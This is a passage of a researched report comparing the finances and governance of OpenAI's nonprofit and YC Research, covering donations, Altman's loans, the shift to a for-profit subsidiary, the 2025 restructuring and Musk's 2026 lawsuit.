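According to a January 2026 court order reproduced by FindLaw, YC Org was OpenAI's fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is an existing charity that accepts tax-deductible gifts for a project still waiting for its own tax exemption. The donor gives up control of the money, and the sponsor decides whether to pass it on.

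Musk is the best documented of the donors behind these grants. According to the order, he first gave through YC Org, on OpenAI's instructions, and switched to donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity once OpenAI had its exemption. He gave about $38 million in all, including $12.7 million to pay for OpenAI's offices from September 2016 to September 2020. Most of the rest came in quarterly payments of $5 million in 2016 and 2017. YC Org was the only source of donated cash that OpenAI reported for 2016, so any cash from Musk that reached OpenAI that year probably came through YC Org.

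Musk's gifts are hard to reconcile with YC Org's return. A single $5 million gift from a private donor in 2016 would have exceeded the 2% cap in the public support test by about $4.7 million, but YC Org reported only $837,460 above the cap from all its donors. Either Musk's early gifts came through an organization whose grants are exempt from the cap, or YC Org got the figure wrong. If the figure was wrong, the return is poor evidence that Altman gave YC Org no large gift in 2016.

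The rest of OpenAI's 2016 contributions came from a loan that Altman almost certainly forgave. He lent OpenAI $3,750,000, on which it recorded $34,637 in interest. OpenAI also reported a non-cash gift of $3,784,637, valued at "Loan Balance", which is exactly the principal plus the interest. It had no loans on its balance sheet at the end of the year, and its public support figures match a single private gift of that size.

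OpenAI listed a $10 million loan from Altman in its application for tax exemption, according to ABC News. He may have lent only part of what he first offered.

If Altman was also YC Research's lender in 2016, he lent the two charities about $9 million that year. OpenAI's debt was gone within months, while YC Research's lasted until 2024, and no public record explains the difference. The precedent at OpenAI makes it somewhat more likely that he forgave YC Research's debt as well.

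### The $1 billion in pledges

According to ProPublica's figures, OpenAI received $130.5 million in contributions from 2016 to 2019, about 13% of the $1 billion that its donors had "committed" at the launch. Another $2.7 million in 2020 brings the total to $133.2 million, the figure OpenAI gave in its motion. The shortfall doesn't prove that donors broke their word, since OpenAI turned to investors in 2019 and may never have asked some donors for the rest.

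OpenAI's headline funding figure grew quickly in late 2015. According to The Verge's summary of the trial exhibits, Altman suggested in emails that October starting with a $100 million commitment from Musk, and asked whether Musk could give another $30 million over five years. VentureBeat reported a commitment to YC Research's projects that month, which may have been the same money. OpenAI wrote in its motion that it announced the $1 billion after a proposal by Musk, but the proposal is redacted in the public copy.

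Musk's account of his giving also changed. He wrote in 2023 that he had donated $100 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, and OpenAI's lawyer pressed him on the discrepancy at trial.

### The two charities side by side

| | YC Research | OpenAI's nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Open-ended research, and technology that no one company should own | At first, to fund AI research and distribute the results; since 2020, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone |
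| Promise of openness | Free use of its intellectual property, in the 2015 announcement; gone by February 2017 | Open-source technology "when applicable", in its founding certificate; gone in April 2020 |
| Main identified donors, 2016–2017 | YC Org | YC Org, Musk, Altman |
| Debt to insiders | $14.1 million in principal, apparently all from Altman; gone by the end of 2024 | $3.75 million from Altman; gone by the end of 2016 |
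| Voting directors in 2016 | 4, none reported as independent | 5, of whom 4 reported as independent |
| Pay in 2016 | $167,000 to $267,000 for four leading investigators | $1.9 million for the research director |
| Spending in 2018 | $3.2 million | $51.5 million |
| Commercial subsidiary | None reported | Yes, from 2019 |

Both charities promised openness and later dropped the wording, but OpenAI's promise had more legal weight. OpenAI put its promise in its certificate of incorporation, the document that sets out a corporation's purpose, while Altman made YC Research's in a blog post. The certificate required OpenAI only to "seek to" open-source its technology when applicable, which left room for judgment.

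OpenAI made firmer statements to the IRS. It wrote in its application that it did not plan to develop commercial products or enter joint ventures with for-profit organisations, and that it would make its research freely available. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, told the Associated Press that a charity may change such plans as long as it reports the changes in its yearly returns, and that OpenAI had done so.

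The YC Research announcement mentioned a process for handling dangerous technology. Altman may have meant something like the "Safety Board" he proposed for the new AI group in the October 2015 emails. The board would have started with himself and Musk, and any dangerous release would have needed its approval as a second check. It is not clear whether he had the same body in mind for YC Research.

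OpenAI offered much higher pay than YC Research. In 2016, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, received a $900,000 salary and a $1 million bonus, which together equalled 38% of YC Research's total spending that year.

OpenAI's count of independent directors, like the laboratory's later counts, included people it should have left out. Altman had a loan and Clark a salary, so neither should have counted, leaving at most three independent directors. But OpenAI's board then grew, and by 2018 it included several people with no post at YC Research. The 2024 return lists nine current directors, as well as former ones.

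OpenAI's larger board dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, then took him back within days. ProPublica's list for that year includes a temporary replacement, Emmett Shear, with pay of $3,720. At YC Research, Clark and Scaglia would both have had to vote against Altman to overrule him.

### Why they took different paths

OpenAI's explanation is that computing became too expensive for a charity. In a published timeline, it says it realised this in early 2017, when work on an AI for the video game Dota required far more computing than expected. That July, Sutskever estimated that hardware for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, would cost less than $10 billion. In a December 2018 email, which OpenAI later published, Musk likewise wrote that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it."

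The returns allow a partial test of this account:

| Year | Donations to OpenAI | Spending by OpenAI's nonprofit | Spending by YC Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | $4.9 million |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | $7.3 million |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | $3.2 million |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $3.3 million | $4.6 million |
| 2020 | $2.7 million | $13.0 million | $6.6 million |

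In its first three years, through the end of 2018, OpenAI received $96.9 million in donations, more than the $91.5 million it spent. Donations to YC Research covered only 56% of its spending in the same period, but the shortfall was less than $7 million, small enough for one wealthy director to cover with a loan.

The trend in OpenAI's costs supports its case better than the totals do. Wages and executive pay fell from 59% of spending in 2016 to 26% in 2018. All other costs rose from $4.6 million in 2016 to $14.0 million in 2017 and $38.4 million in 2018. Computing probably accounts for much of that rise, since cloud services were already OpenAI's largest expense after pay in 2016, at $2.3 million. If these costs had kept growing at the same rate, they would have reached roughly $300 million in 2020, about six times the most OpenAI ever raised from donors in a year.

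Cost is a good explanation for why OpenAI looked for investors. YC Research had no comparable costs, and a study of cash payments or an experimental computing system offered investors little prospect of a return.

Cost explains less about the form OpenAI chose, because its founders also discussed working with an existing company, and Musk suggested a merger with Tesla. Cost also doesn't explain the end of the open-source promise. KTVU's *Live updates* on the trial's closing arguments gives a different reason, that OpenAI did not want to speed up its rivals' progress.

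### The company under the charity

OpenAI decided in 2018 to create a for-profit subsidiary and launched it in 2019. It was a "capped-profit" company, meaning investors' returns had a set limit. Fortune (2025) explains that Microsoft and other backers were willing to invest billions but not to donate them. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, more than seven times what the nonprofit received in donations from 2016 to 2020.

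The work moved to the company almost at once. In 2019 the charity paid Sutskever and Greg Brockman, then its chief technology officer, $29,167 each, exactly two months' pay at their 2018 rate. Related organisations paid them after that, so the staff probably changed employers around the end of February.

The charity that remained spent $5.6 million from 2021 to 2023, about half of OpenResearch's $11.3 million. At the end of 2024 it reported total assets of $14.7 million, although investors had valued its subsidiary at $157 billion that year. Its balance sheet therefore shows almost nothing of what it controlled. By then its related companies were paying most of its directors, and the chair, Bret Taylor, received $140,000.

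OpenAI restructured again in October 2025. The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. The charity received about 26% of the company and kept the right to appoint and remove its directors. The charity also changed its name to the OpenAI Foundation, but it still files under OpenAI Inc.'s original tax number. It and OpenResearch are both charities from 2015 that now have new names. The foundation's influence now rests on its shares in the company and its right to appoint directors, while OpenResearch does its research itself.

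### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in federal court in August 2024. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he accused Altman and Brockman of shifting OpenAI into a moneymaking venture behind his back. His lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said there was substantial evidence that OpenAI's leaders had knowingly given Musk false assurances about its charitable mission and enriched themselves, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

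OpenAI replied that Musk had attached no restrictions to his gifts, that he had known about the plans for a for-profit arm, and that the nonprofit still controlled the company. It called Musk, who owns the rival AI firm xAI, a frustrated competitor. The two sides agreed that in 2017 the founders feared donations would not be enough. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* quotes Musk's acknowledgment of this in his own court filing. According to the same filing, Musk insisted that any new entity support the nonprofit's mission.

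In its defence against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI argued that he had never legally donated cash to it, because he had given the money to YC Org and the two donor-advised funds, which owned the money by the time they passed it on. OpenAI said he therefore had no right to sue over how it used the money. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, still let the case go to trial.

A donor who keeps no interest in a gift may struggle to enforce its purpose. That job falls mainly to the state attorney general, and California's had refused to let Musk sue on the state's behalf. Altman had lent money to YC Research, so he could at least claim it back.

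On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* argues that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce the rules for nonprofits.

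The Free Press Journal reported that Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Unless he succeeds, his case will end without a ruling on whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed the trust of the charity's donors when they turned to investors.
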